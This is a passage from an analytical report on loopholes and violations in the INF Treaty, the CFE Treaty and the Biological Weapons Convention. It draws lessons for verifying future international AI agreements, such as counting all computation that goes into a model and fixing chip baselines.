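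- The missile was not "to be used in a ground-based mode".
- The launch took place at a test site, from a fixed launcher used only for tests.
- The launcher looked different from the launchers of ground-based missiles.

In November 2018 the US Director of National Intelligence, Daniel Coats, explained how Russia had allegedly abused this clause. His statement, published as ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, dates the start of the programme to the mid-2000s, probably, and the first tests to the late 2000s. By 2015 Russia had finished a full series of flights of two kinds:

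| Launcher | Distance flown | Lawful explanation for an outside observer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, on land | Well over 500 km | A naval or air-launched missile on a permitted test |
| Mobile, on land | Under 500 km | A ground-launched missile too short in range for the ban |

Each flight looked permissible by itself. But if both used the same missile, Russia had a weapon that could fly to a banned range and be launched from a truck.

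The treaty did not permit Russia to combine the tests in this way. The clause protected only missiles not intended for basing on land, so if Russia meant to put the 9M729 on trucks, the long flights from the fixed launcher were already illegal. Another paragraph of Article VII treated all missiles of a type as banned if one of them was. Russia therefore broke the treaty with every 9M729 it deployed, even if no mobile launcher had ever fired one beyond 500 km.

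The clause made the violation hard to detect. The United States saw cruise missile tests at Kapustin Yar in southern Russia from 2008, and at first had no reason to object. Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, testified in 2015 that Russia could have been developing a new naval or air-launched missile, and that the United States learned otherwise only later in the series. The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that this is partly why the Obama administration never released decisive evidence, since no single test proved the violation.

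The United States raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and made it public in July 2014. The State Department's compliance reports repeated the charge every year and slowly added detail. By Coats's account, Russia first denied that any such missile existed, then admitted that there was a 9M729 after the United States published that designation in late 2017, but denied that it could reach 500 km. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called it an upgraded version of the missile for the short-range Iskander system, and said that it had flown less than 480 km when fired at maximum range in September 2017. In January 2019 Russia showed a 9M729 canister to foreign officers and journalists, though American and NATO officials did not attend. Russia said that the extra length held a bigger warhead and guidance system.

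The display proved little because it showed only a closed container. The flight proved little because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, and a short flight does not show how far a missile could go on a full tank.

Another weakness of the American case was that outsiders had to take the test data on trust. In October 2018 even NATO allies with access to American briefings called a violation only "the most plausible assessment", and they did not endorse the finding without reservation until that December. The circumstantial evidence is strong, though. Coats said that Russia had never answered questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher. Russia could have said that those flights were tests of a naval missile, as a source in its defence ministry told a newspaper in 2014 about a 2,600 km flight, but the Congressional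 Research Service found no sign that Russian officials had ever made that argument to American ones. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine in recent months and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If they were right, the Russian denial was false.

Under an AI agreement, a developer could use the same method to exceed a limit on training, by splitting a large run into smaller ones at different data centres, each below the threshold, or by describing part of the work as inference. An inspector who saw only one site would find nothing wrong. The INF rule that one banned missile made the whole type banned suggests counting all the computation that went into a model, wherever and whenever it took place. But an inspector would still have to learn that the separate runs belonged to the same model, and American intelligence needed several years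 to make the equivalent connection in the Russian case.

### Russia's counter-charges

Russia accused the United States of three violations. The United States rejected all of them.

**Target missiles.** To test its missile defences, the United States fired target missiles built partly from old rocket motors. One of them, the Hera, flew about 1,000 km. Russia said that these were in effect banned missiles, but its case was poor. The treaty expressly allowed booster rockets for research, within limits such as using only fixed launchers and having no more than 35 of them per party. It also banned only missiles meant to deliver weapons, and the targets had never carried warheads.

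**Armed drones.** The treaty defined a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. An armed drone fits that description quite well. The United States argued that a drone, unlike a missile, comes back and can fly again. The Congressional Research Service adds that a drone may not be unmanned because it has a pilot on the ground, but this reading is strained, since nobody is aboard. The better American argument is that the definition begins with the word "missile", which ordinarily does not include an aircraft that lands after its mission. Even so, Russia's reading of the text was reasonable. The negotiators in 1987 were not thinking of armed drones, and the two governments never agreed on how to treat them.

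American warships use the Mk 41, a set of vertical tubes, to fire both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. In May 2016 the United States opened a missile defence site in Romania that used a version of the Mk 41 on land. Russia said that this version was a launcher for banned missiles. The treaty banned a type of launcher once it had launched or contained a ground-launched missile of the banned range. Mk 41s had fired Tomahawks only from ships, so those launches did not count. The United States also said that the version in Romania lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks.

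Russia could not check that claim from outside, and the treaty's drafting was at fault. Earlier arms control agreements had required visible differences between similar systems with different purposes. The INF Treaty required them for test launchers but not for interceptor launchers. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the US Defense Department fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a Mk 41 on an island off California, and it flew more than 500 km. The test broke no treaty by then. It showed that Russia's worry about the design had some basis, but not that the launchers in Romania could do the same without modification.

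In January 2019, according to press reports, Russia offered to demonstrate that the 9M729 could not reach the banned range if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. It had a good reason to reject a demonstration of the 9M729, because looking at a missile does not reveal its range. But it could still have offered a demonstration in Romania without giving up much.

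### Why the United States left

President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, citing Russia's violation and China's absence. In the formal steps that followed, the United States mentioned only Russia. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* records that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in "material breach" on 4 December and gave it 60 days to comply. Both countries suspended their obligations in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

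Without Russia's violation, leaving the treaty would have been much harder for the United States. The violation gave it a legal ground for suspension and persuaded the NATO allies to support withdrawal. The allies did not object to China's missiles, and they valued the treaty for keeping Russian missiles out of range. China's force was already large well before 2018, yet the Trump administration, like its predecessor, supported the treaty until that year. In December 2017 it promised to drop its countermeasures if Russia complied.

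But the violation does not fully explain the decision to withdraw. James Mattis, the defense secretary, had said in early 2017 that the Russian missile would bring no "significant military advantage", and leaving the treaty did nothing to remove the missile. *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (Woolf, 2019) reports that Representatives Adam Smith and Jim Cooper objected that withdrawal gave Russia a "free pass" when the United States should have punished it. Withdrawal made more sense as a response to China, because it allowed the United States to put land-based missiles in Asia. John Bolton, the national security adviser who took the decision to Moscow, had argued in 2011 that the United States should widen the treaty or leave it, partly because of China. The day after the treaty ended, the new defense secretary, Mark Esper, said that he would like to place such missiles in Asia within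 months.

Most likely, Russia's violation made US withdrawal possible and China's missiles made it attractive. If Russia had destroyed its 9M729 missiles in 2018, the treaty would probably have survived for some years, but under growing pressure from Americans who saw it as constraining the United States and not China. If China had joined the treaty or kept its missile force small, the United States would have had more reason to stay in and keep pressing Russia to comply.

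Russia, too, could have left openly. It had complained for years about its neighbours' missiles, and the withdrawal clause was meant for such cases. But leaving would have freed the United States to build missiles as well. Coats thought Russia wanted to keep the United States bound while it built its own. A party that dislikes an agreement can keep the other side bound by violating it secretly instead of withdrawing, for as long as the violation stays secret.

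An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same pressure, perhaps much sooner. China needed decades to build its missile force, but a third country with enough chips might catch up within a few years if the United States and China froze their AI development. Each of them would then have a grievance that the other could not remedy.

### Missiles since 2019

When the treaty ended, President Vladimir Putin announced a moratorium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, Russia would not deploy the missiles in "any given region" until American-made ones appeared there. In December 2021, Russia proposed a variant that would have barred both Russia and the United States from placing the missiles abroad, or at home within reach of the other's territory. NATO governments put little trust in the moratorium because,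 by the American account, Russia had already deployed several battalions of 9M729s in 2018.

The first American deployment was in Asia. In April 2024 the United States took Typhon, a ground launcher for Tomahawks and other missiles, to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. In July 2024 President Biden announced that an American unit with Tomahawks would go to Germany from 2026. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said the Oreshnik was based on the RS-26, which had stayed outside the treaty because of a single long-range test flight.

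On 4 August 2025 Russia declared that it no longer felt bound by its moratorium. Its foreign ministry said that American-made missiles were in effect being deployed in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The ministry pointed in particular to the plans for Germany (Millennium Post, *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium*, 2025). Russia has since placed the Oreshnik missile in Belarus, one of the Soviet successor states that took part in the treaty's compliance commission.

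The American deployment to Germany then fell through. In May 2026 Trump announced cuts to US forces there, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz suggested that the missile unit would not come. Merz blamed depleted American stocks after the wars in Iran and Ukraine, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US approves sale of Tomahawk missiles to Germany*. In July he announced that Germany would instead buy Tomahawks and station them in Germany. Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026) reports that the purchase includes Typhon launchers and that the numbers are secret. The Tomahawk's range is about 1,600 km, according to ABC News' *Germany reaches deal with US to buy long-range Tomahawk missiles, Merz says* (2026). Germany also plans to spend €12 billion on its own cruise and hypersonic missiles, according to defence ministry documents that Politico obtained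 and Militarnyi's *Germany Invests €12 Billion in Its Own Cruise and Hypersonic Missiles* (2026) describes.

Nearly 40 years after Kohl gave up the Pershings, Germany is again acquiring American-made missiles in the range the INF Treaty banned. The treaty covered the parties' own missiles, and would have stopped this sale only because it barred the United States from producing the missiles. Putin's moratorium referred to "U.S.-made" missiles, so it would have covered these whoever owned them, but not the ones Germany plans to build itself.

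In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said that placing such American missiles in Europe, especially in Norway, would destroy the basis for strategic stability talks with the United States, according to Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026). Москва 24's *Европа может вернуться к переговорам с Россией по неразмещению ракет* (2026), a Russian report of a Financial Times story from November, says that European governments may return to talks with Russia on not deploying missiles.

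Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to a report for a Russian state outlet (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Before the summit, *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (The Moscow Times, 2026) described talks on a shared commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Neither the agreement nor the talks limit how many missiles the three countries may build, and China would have the most to lose from a limit on land-based missiles.

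## The treaty on conventional forces in Europe: equipment moved beyond the Urals

The INF ban applied worldwide. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which came three years later, covered many more weapons, but only in one region. The 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union moved about 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns out of the region.

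### The zone and the ceilings

The treaty applied to the parties' land in Europe "from the Atlantic Ocean to the Ural Mountains", according to the text archived by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. It limited each bloc to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. It set lower limits for the middle of the continent, where a surprise attack would have started. Each state had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to get down to its limit, mostly by destroying the surplus while inspectors watched.

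NATO wanted the treaty because the Soviet Union had far more heavy weapons in Europe than anyone else. This table uses Soviet figures from the Federation of American Scientists' *Soviet Force Reductions*, which reproduces part of a 1991 US Senate report:

| | Ceiling for each bloc | Soviet holdings in the zone, July 1988 | Soviet holdings in the zone at signature | Moved beyond the Urals, 1989–90 |
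|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 41,580 | 21,658 | 16,400 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 57,800 | 31,615 | 15,900 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 42,400 | 15,018 | 25,000 |
| Total | 70,000 | 141,780 | 68,291 | 57,300 |

(The holdings at signature include units that the Soviet Union left out of its own count.)

Relocation thus explains more than three-quarters of the fall in Soviet holdings. The Soviet Union destroyed, exported or converted most of the rest.

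### Why the equipment moved

The Soviet Union had plausible reasons for moving much of the equipment. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces in Europe by 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft without waiting for a treaty. Soviet troops also had to leave Eastern Europe under agreements with the governments there. Soviet officials said they also lacked storage space west of the Urals and had too few destruction plants in the zone to meet the treaty's deadlines.

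Citing a shortage of destruction plants comes close to admitting that the Soviet Union moved weapons partly to avoid having to destroy them on time. It also moved about three times as many guns as Gorbachev had announced it would cut. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) concludes that the movement resulted partly from unilateral cuts and the retreat from Eastern Europe, and partly from the Soviet defence establishment's wish to avoid the destruction requirements.

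American officials had told the committee in 1990 that the treaty would make the Soviet Union destroy some 100,000 pieces of equipment. After the move, it had to destroy about 23,000. The move also reduced inspections, because the number a state had to accept depended on how many of its units held equipment limited by the treaty. The Soviet count of such units fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, according to an official American history in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists.

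This was a scope gap because the equipment left before any state had signed the treaty and went to places outside the treaty's zone. Douglas Hogg, a British minister, told Parliament in March 1991 that the stockpile was "not illegal under the treaty" but was a cause for concern (Hansard, 1991). Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires states not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it takes effect, but that duty starts only at signature.

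The gap mattered more for some of the treaty's aims than for others. The preamble gave priority to eliminating "the capability for launching surprise attack", and moving tanks more than a thousand kilometres east helped with that. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, thought the Soviet Union would need months to turn the stored equipment into an army. But the equipment was still usable, and a future government could have brought it back.

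A smaller part of the movement probably broke the rules. The treaty's ceilings would not take effect for years, but a protocol required accurate data from the day of signature. American officials first suspected that the Soviet Union had failed to declare 20,000 to 40,000 items, and by January 1991 they had cut the estimate to 2,000 or 3,000. Richard Kerr, the acting head of the CIA, thought the Soviet Union had declared what it intended to have in the zone when the treaty took effect. Failing to declare equipment that was still on its way east on 19 November, the day of signature, was a violation.

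### Army divisions in the navy

The Soviet data also revealed that three motor rifle divisions now belonged to the navy, either as naval infantry or in a new coastal defence force. They had 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 guns, and the Soviet Union did not count any of these toward its limits. It also left out 1,701 armoured personnel carriers that belonged to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran its land-based nuclear missiles.

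The Soviet Union argued that the negotiating mandate had excluded naval forces and that the treaty therefore did not cover equipment under naval command. In December 1990 the defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov, told American negotiators that this equipment might belong in some future naval treaty. The chief American negotiator, James Woolsey, answered that the United States would accept this "over my dead body".

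The Soviet reading was wrong. Article III counted "all" tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in the zone except in seven listed cases, such as museum pieces and weapons awaiting export, and the list did not mention the navy. A mandate can help interpret unclear wording, but this wording was clear. All 21 other signatories, including the Soviet Union's allies, rejected its position.

The argument about the Strategic Rocket Forces was better, because one exception covered personnel carriers in organizations that handle internal security in peacetime, and troops who guard nuclear missiles arguably do that. The drafters had foreseen that a government might use its police to hide army vehicles, so they limited each state to 1,000 uncounted infantry fighting vehicles in such organizations. They were less careful about the navy, presumably because they thought Article III had already settled the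 matter.

The naval transfer was a reclassification, and the Soviet Union would have been in breach if it had kept its position once the ceilings took effect. In November 1990 its only breach was an incomplete declaration. The delay before entry into force helped the other governments. The treaty could not take effect until all 22 states had ratified it, and in February 1991 the US secretary of state, James Baker, announced that President Bush would not send it to the Senate until the dispute was over.

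### The repair of June 1991

On 14 June 1991 the Soviet Union made two statements in Vienna, and they differed in legal force.

The first, the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), dealt with the naval units and was legally binding. The Soviet Union accepted that all land-based equipment in the zone would count "irrespective of assignment", apart from listed exceptions. It kept the divisions in the navy but agreed to 3,738 further reductions, the number of items they held. The terms were generous, since it could meet 753 of these reductions by converting personnel carriers into a type the treaty did not limit. This only required taking the seats out of one side and welding in ammunition racks. It could also withdraw 1,492 items beyond the Urals if it destroyed an equal number there. The rocket forces' carriers remained uncounted.

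The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American legal commentary, explains that neither side had to give up its reading of Article III. The Senate committee complained and would have preferred the Soviets to formally abandon theirs. But the rule about assignment closed the loophole whichever reading was right, and demanding a public retreat might have caused months of delay.

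The second statement covered the equipment beyond the Urals and was only a political promise, with "will" where the binding statement had "shall". In its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 guns by the end of 1995. These 14,500 items were about a quarter of what it had moved. It also promised not to store the rest in sets ready for military units. Other states could use satellites to look for evidence of the destruction but had no right to inspect it.

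Russia inherited this promise but fulfilled it late. It destroyed little between 1992 and 1995. Six weeks before the deadline, General Dmitri Kharchenko told the other parties that Russia could not afford to finish, and that weather and neglect had made the equipment useless anyway. In 1996 the parties accepted a new deadline of 2000. Russia agreed to leave the hatches and engine covers of weather-damaged vehicles open and to let foreign experts examine them. It also made its pledge depend on "the availability of financial resources" (*Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation*, Overheid.nl, 1997). Russia formally met the 2000 deadline by counting up to 2,300 armoured vehicles in place of tanks, but it still had to destroy the tanks. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* reports that Russia finished destroying them in June 2003,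 twelve years after the promise.

The parties therefore closed about a quarter of the gap, slowly and without inspectors. They might not have done even that if the United States had been unable to withhold ratification.

The treaty also contained an unusual safeguard against stockpiles outside the zone. Article XIX let any party withdraw if another increased its holdings outside the treaty's limits enough to pose "an obvious threat to the balance of forces" in the zone. The clause could not force a party to destroy equipment, but it made a large build-up riskier for the party attempting it.

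### Choosing a cut-off date

The CFE Treaty based the amount each state had to destroy partly on its holdings on the day of signature, so moving equipment out of the zone after that day gained a state little. But the talks had begun in March 1989, which gave the Soviet Union 20 months before signature to move tanks out of the zone and avoid having to destroy them. The Senate committee thought that the only practical alternative was to negotiate faster.

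The treaty could conceivably have used an earlier baseline, because the Soviet Union had supplied figures for July 1988. The Soviet Union eventually accepted a limit of 13,150 tanks, which required it to eliminate about 8,500 of the tanks it held at signature. If the baseline had been the 1988 figures, it would have had to eliminate about 28,400.

The negotiators might not have got such a baseline. The Soviet generals already disliked the treaty, and a 1988 baseline would have more than tripled the number of tanks they had to give up. It would also have penalised Gorbachev for cutting his forces early, unless the treaty gave credit for weapons that he could show he had destroyed. Nobody had checked the 1988 figures, either. Inspectors began their 120 days of baseline visits only in July 1992, when the parties started to apply the treaty.

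The date also has to be in the past when someone first proposes it, because announcing a future date invites a rush to act before it. The INF Treaty's date, about five weeks before signature, may have been too late to cover the SS-23s that the Soviet Union gave to its allies.

The parties handled the problem better in the Baltic states. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regained independence in 1991 and chose not to join the treaty, so its zone no longer covered their land, where hundreds of Soviet tanks remained. In October 1991 the 22 signatories agreed that all Soviet equipment present there "on or after 19 November 1990" would still count against Soviet limits (Overheid.nl, 1992). Baker had explained a few months earlier that leaving Soviet forces in the Baltic region out of the treaty would give Moscow an incentive to put as many there as it could.

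An AI agreement could apply the same rule to chips. Each chip that a party held on a fixed past date would count against that party until it proved that the chip had been destroyed or that another party had accepted responsibility for it. Sending chips to a non-party would not lower the count. An inventory that starts only when the treaty takes effect, like the 120-day count of chips in one draft AI treaty, would miss any chips sent away during the negotiations. Sales and shipping records might supply the earlier baseline. However, chips are much easier to hide than tanks, and American intelligence struggled to track even the tanks.

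### Weapons in territory that no party governed

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and its successor states divided its army and its treaty limits. Some of the army's equipment ended up with separatists in Transnistria in Moldova, Abkhazia and South Ossetia in Georgia, and Nagorno-Karabakh in Azerbaijan. Diplomats called it "unaccounted-for treaty-limited equipment". The Jamestown Foundation's *Gudauta Base and Unaccounted-For Treaty-Limited Equipment* closely links this equipment to the four conflicts.

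All four places were inside the zone, so Article III covered the tanks there. But the ceilings limited what each "State Party" held, and the separatists were not one. Moldova could not destroy tanks in Transnistria or take inspectors to see them, because its government did not control the territory. The treaty's geographic coverage therefore did not help where no party to the treaty was in control.

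Armenia and Azerbaijan had a related dispute with Russia. Russia reported transferring equipment to Armenia, but Armenia did not report the same numbers. Azerbaijan refused to accept tanks and guns that the departing army had left stripped or broken, and it said it could not account for its losses in Nagorno-Karabakh, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each government had a plausible excuse, and the treaty's consultative group could not settle the Armenian discrepancy.

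If separatists seized the weapons, no party broke its limits, and the treaty had a scope gap. If a government gave them the weapons, or commanded the forces that used them, the weapons arguably still belonged in that government's count, and leaving them out was a violation. Outsiders had little chance of telling which had happened without access to the territory. The drafters could have narrowed the problem by making the last party to hold a weapon responsible for it until someone else formally took it over, as they had done with Soviet equipment in the Baltic states.

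Russia's own forces were easier to deal with. Russia promised at a 1999 summit in Istanbul to withdraw them from Moldova and Georgia. By November 2001 it had destroyed or removed its last 364 treaty-limited weapons in Moldova, including 108 tanks. But the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Weapons Reductions in Moldova* notes that 42,000 tons of other arms and ammunition remained.

### Russia's suspension and withdrawal

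The Istanbul summit also produced an updated treaty that replaced the limits for two blocs, one of which no longer existed. NATO governments refused to ratify it while Russian troops stayed in Moldova and Georgia. Russia said ratification and the troops were separate matters. It also objected that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had joined NATO without being subject to any CFE limits. Those four states could not sign the original treaty because it had no provision for new parties. Russia's complaint was legitimate, but the updated treaty was meant to address it, and the presence of Russia's own troops in Moldova and Georgia was delaying its ratification.

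President Putin suspended Russia's participation by decree in July 2007, and Russia stopped sending data and accepting inspections that December. Euronews (2015) reports the Kremlin's stated reason at the time, that Russia was complying and its partners were not. The treaty let a party withdraw on 150 days' notice but had no clause on suspension, and the United States has always said that Russia had no valid legal basis for suspending. Russia could have left lawfully in 2007, but by suspending instead, it ended inspections of its own forces and kept its seat in the consultative group until March 2015.

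The other parties went on applying the treaty among themselves. In 2011 the United States stopped carrying out some of its duties toward Russia. *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) quotes the researcher Alexander Graef, who observed that the treaty's remaining value lay in the exchange of information and the inspections, not in its numerical limits. Even Belarus, Russia's closest ally, still took part.

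Putin began Russia's formal withdrawal in May 2023, and it took effect on 7 November, according to European Pravda's *Russia Completely Withdraws from Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* (2023). The United States and several NATO allies responded by suspending their participation in December 2023, and others followed in 2024. Because they suspended participation instead of withdrawing, they can resume the treaty without negotiating and ratifying a new one.

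## The Biological Weapons Convention: broad wording without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, permanently bans making or keeping germs and toxins for hostile purposes. Unlike the CFE Treaty, which covered tanks and guns within a defined area, it has no geographic limit and no list of weapons. But it set up no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale for as long as it was a party.

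### A ban defined by purpose

Under Article I, in the text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), each party agrees never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents and toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventing disease.) The article does not list specific germs. A laboratory may keep a vial of anthrax bacteria to test vaccines but not to fill bombs. A tonne of anthrax spores would be unlawful almost anywhere, because vaccine testing does not require that much.

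Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. It covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of reports on the Geneva talks by the analyst Richard Guthrie. The INF parties could lawfully replace their banned missiles with ones fired from ships, but a state that replaced anthrax weapons with an engineered virus would still violate the BWC. In August 2026 the chair of the talks drew attention to reports that artificial intelligence had designed viruses unknown in nature. Article I already covers any such virus made for hostile use.

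Other articles deal with relocation and proxies. Article III forbids parties to transfer banned items to anyone or to help any state acquire them. Article IV obliges each party to prohibit and prevent the banned activities in its territory and "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". Germany could test gas on the Volga without breaching the Versailles ban on making it "in Germany", but a BWC party that moved its work abroad in the same way would still be in breach.

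Few arms control agreements cover as much as the Biological Weapons Convention. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the United Nations disarmament office's guide to the treaty, lists 189 parties. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also defines its ban by purpose, but has more detailed rules on nationals and trade than the biological treaty does.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972. Within two years, its leaders had ordered a new weapons programme based on modern genetics and founded an organization called Biopreparat to run much of it. Many Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the United States was still making biological weapons, although President Nixon had renounced them in 1969.

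On paper Biopreparat was a civilian enterprise that developed vaccines and medicines, and it really did make some. The Ministry of Defence set its weapons tasks, and generals ran it. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until 1992, later put its workforce at more than 30,000 people on about 40 sites, and the whole Soviet programme, with the army's own laboratories, at about 60,000. These are one insider's estimates, but nobody disputes that it was the largest biological weapons programme ever. Four of the sites show how it worked:

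| Site | Civilian role | Weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| Obolensk, near Moscow | Microbiology institute | Plague, anthrax and tularemia, including strains that resist antibiotics |
| Vector, near Novosibirsk | Virology institute | Smallpox and Marburg virus |
| Institute in Leningrad | Research on pure biological products | Ways to process agents into fine particles |
| Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan | Plant for pesticides and similar products | Mass production of anthrax in wartime |

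Alibek, who had managed Stepnogorsk, said the plant could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year of an order to mobilise. That figure was the plant's capacity, not the size of a stockpile. The plant was kept ready, and the government could describe it as a pesticide factory.

The first public sign of the programme came from an army laboratory that was not part of Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, while the BWC's parties were meeting in Geneva to review the treaty, and got the same answer. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

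Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and changed his mind. The researchers interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been on Monday 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran south from the army laboratory to the edge of the city, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction that day. Tainted meat could not have produced this pattern, which was consistent with a plume of spores from the laboratory. The team estimated that less than a gram had escaped.

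By then defectors had described the programme from inside. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed the Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and told British officials that Biopreparat was developing biological weapons. The American and British governments protested privately in 1990, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols, which Soviet officials said were all for defence against disease. The experts did not believe this but could not disprove it during the visit. Alibek, who had helped to receive them, defected to the United States in 1992.

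Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In 1992 he admitted that the country had continued the programme in breach of the treaty, ordered an end to it, and told a newspaper that military work had caused the deaths. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to allow visits to one another's sites. The visits stopped within a few years, after disputes over reciprocity, and Russia never opened its army laboratories.

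The Soviet biological weapons program violated the convention, and better drafting would not have prevented it. Biopreparat's civilian label had no legal effect, because Article I restricts work according to its purpose, regardless of who does it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, attributes the failure to a lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting. That explanation is correct but incomplete. The United States had strong suspicions by 1980, but the treaty gave it few ways to act on them beyond consulting the Soviet Union or complaining to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

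The breadth of the ban also made the cheating harder to prove. Plague bacteria and a fermenter are legal if their owner is making vaccines, whereas any SS-20 that an INF inspector found after the deadline was a violation.

### Gaps in the text

The verbs in Article I do not include "research". A government may study how to make a pathogen more dangerous if its purpose is protective, and it is the first judge of its own purpose. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret American projects that tested this freedom:

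- The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, to learn how well it worked.
- A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from parts on open sale, to find out whether terrorists could do the same. It made only harmless relatives of anthrax.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered and that might defeat the American vaccine.

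The United States said that all three were defensive and therefore lawful. That is convincing for the factory, and arguable for the anthrax strain if the quantities were small. The bomblet is harder to defend, because the second paragraph of Article I, which covers weapons and equipment "designed to use" such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict, has no exception for protective work. In the 1970s Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the paragraph covered, and the United States objected. The Red Cross overview *The Biological Weapons Convention* summarises the American view that the ban applied to items whose design showed that they could have no other use, or that they were intended to be capable of the prohibited use. A copy of a Soviet germ bomblet seems to meet that standard. The CIA argued that its model had no fuse and that nobody meant to use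 it in war.

US government lawyers disagreed about whether the treaty allowed the bomblet, and no outside body could settle the question. The United States had also left the projects out of the yearly declarations that parties make to build confidence, so other governments learned of them from a newspaper.

The second gap, states that have not joined the convention, is small today. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) records that Comoros and Kiribati joined that year and that eight states remained outside. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190 parties, one more than the United Nations does. Israel has not signed, and Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified.

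The gap was more serious in the 1980s. Iraq had signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the Security Council required it to after the Gulf War. Before ratifying, it made thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin and loaded some into bombs and missile warheads. The treaty's main obligations did not yet bind Iraq, though as a signatory it arguably had a weaker duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. An American supplier had sold it cultures of both bacteria under export licences. Article III would have forbidden the sale if the United States had knowingly helped a weapons programme, but the buyers gave peaceful reasons, and ordinary laboratories do buy these cultures.

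Private laboratories are the third gap. Article IV leaves each government to police them through its own laws, and Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 extended a similar duty to all states without giving anyone a right to inspect. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sprayed anthrax from the roof of its building in Tokyo. Nobody fell ill, because the cult had used a harmless strain meant for animal vaccines. Japan had been a party to the convention since 1982 and had a law against biological weapons, so it had arguably done what Article IV required. The authorities identified what the cult had sprayed only after its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

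### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a verification protocol that would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories. A new international organization would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspicious ones when a party asked. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages.

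The United States rejected it that July and said that no redrafting would help. It argued that the visits would not catch a country determined to cheat and would expose American defence work and the trade secrets of its biotechnology firms. Wasil and colleagues mention only the concern about trade secrets. The three secret projects became public six weeks later, and critics suspected that the United States had rejected the proposal to protect them.

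The United States kept its position under a later administration. Tucker reports in *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification* that in December 2009 an Obama administration official, Ellen Tauscher, told the parties that a binding protocol "would not achieve meaningful verification or greater security".

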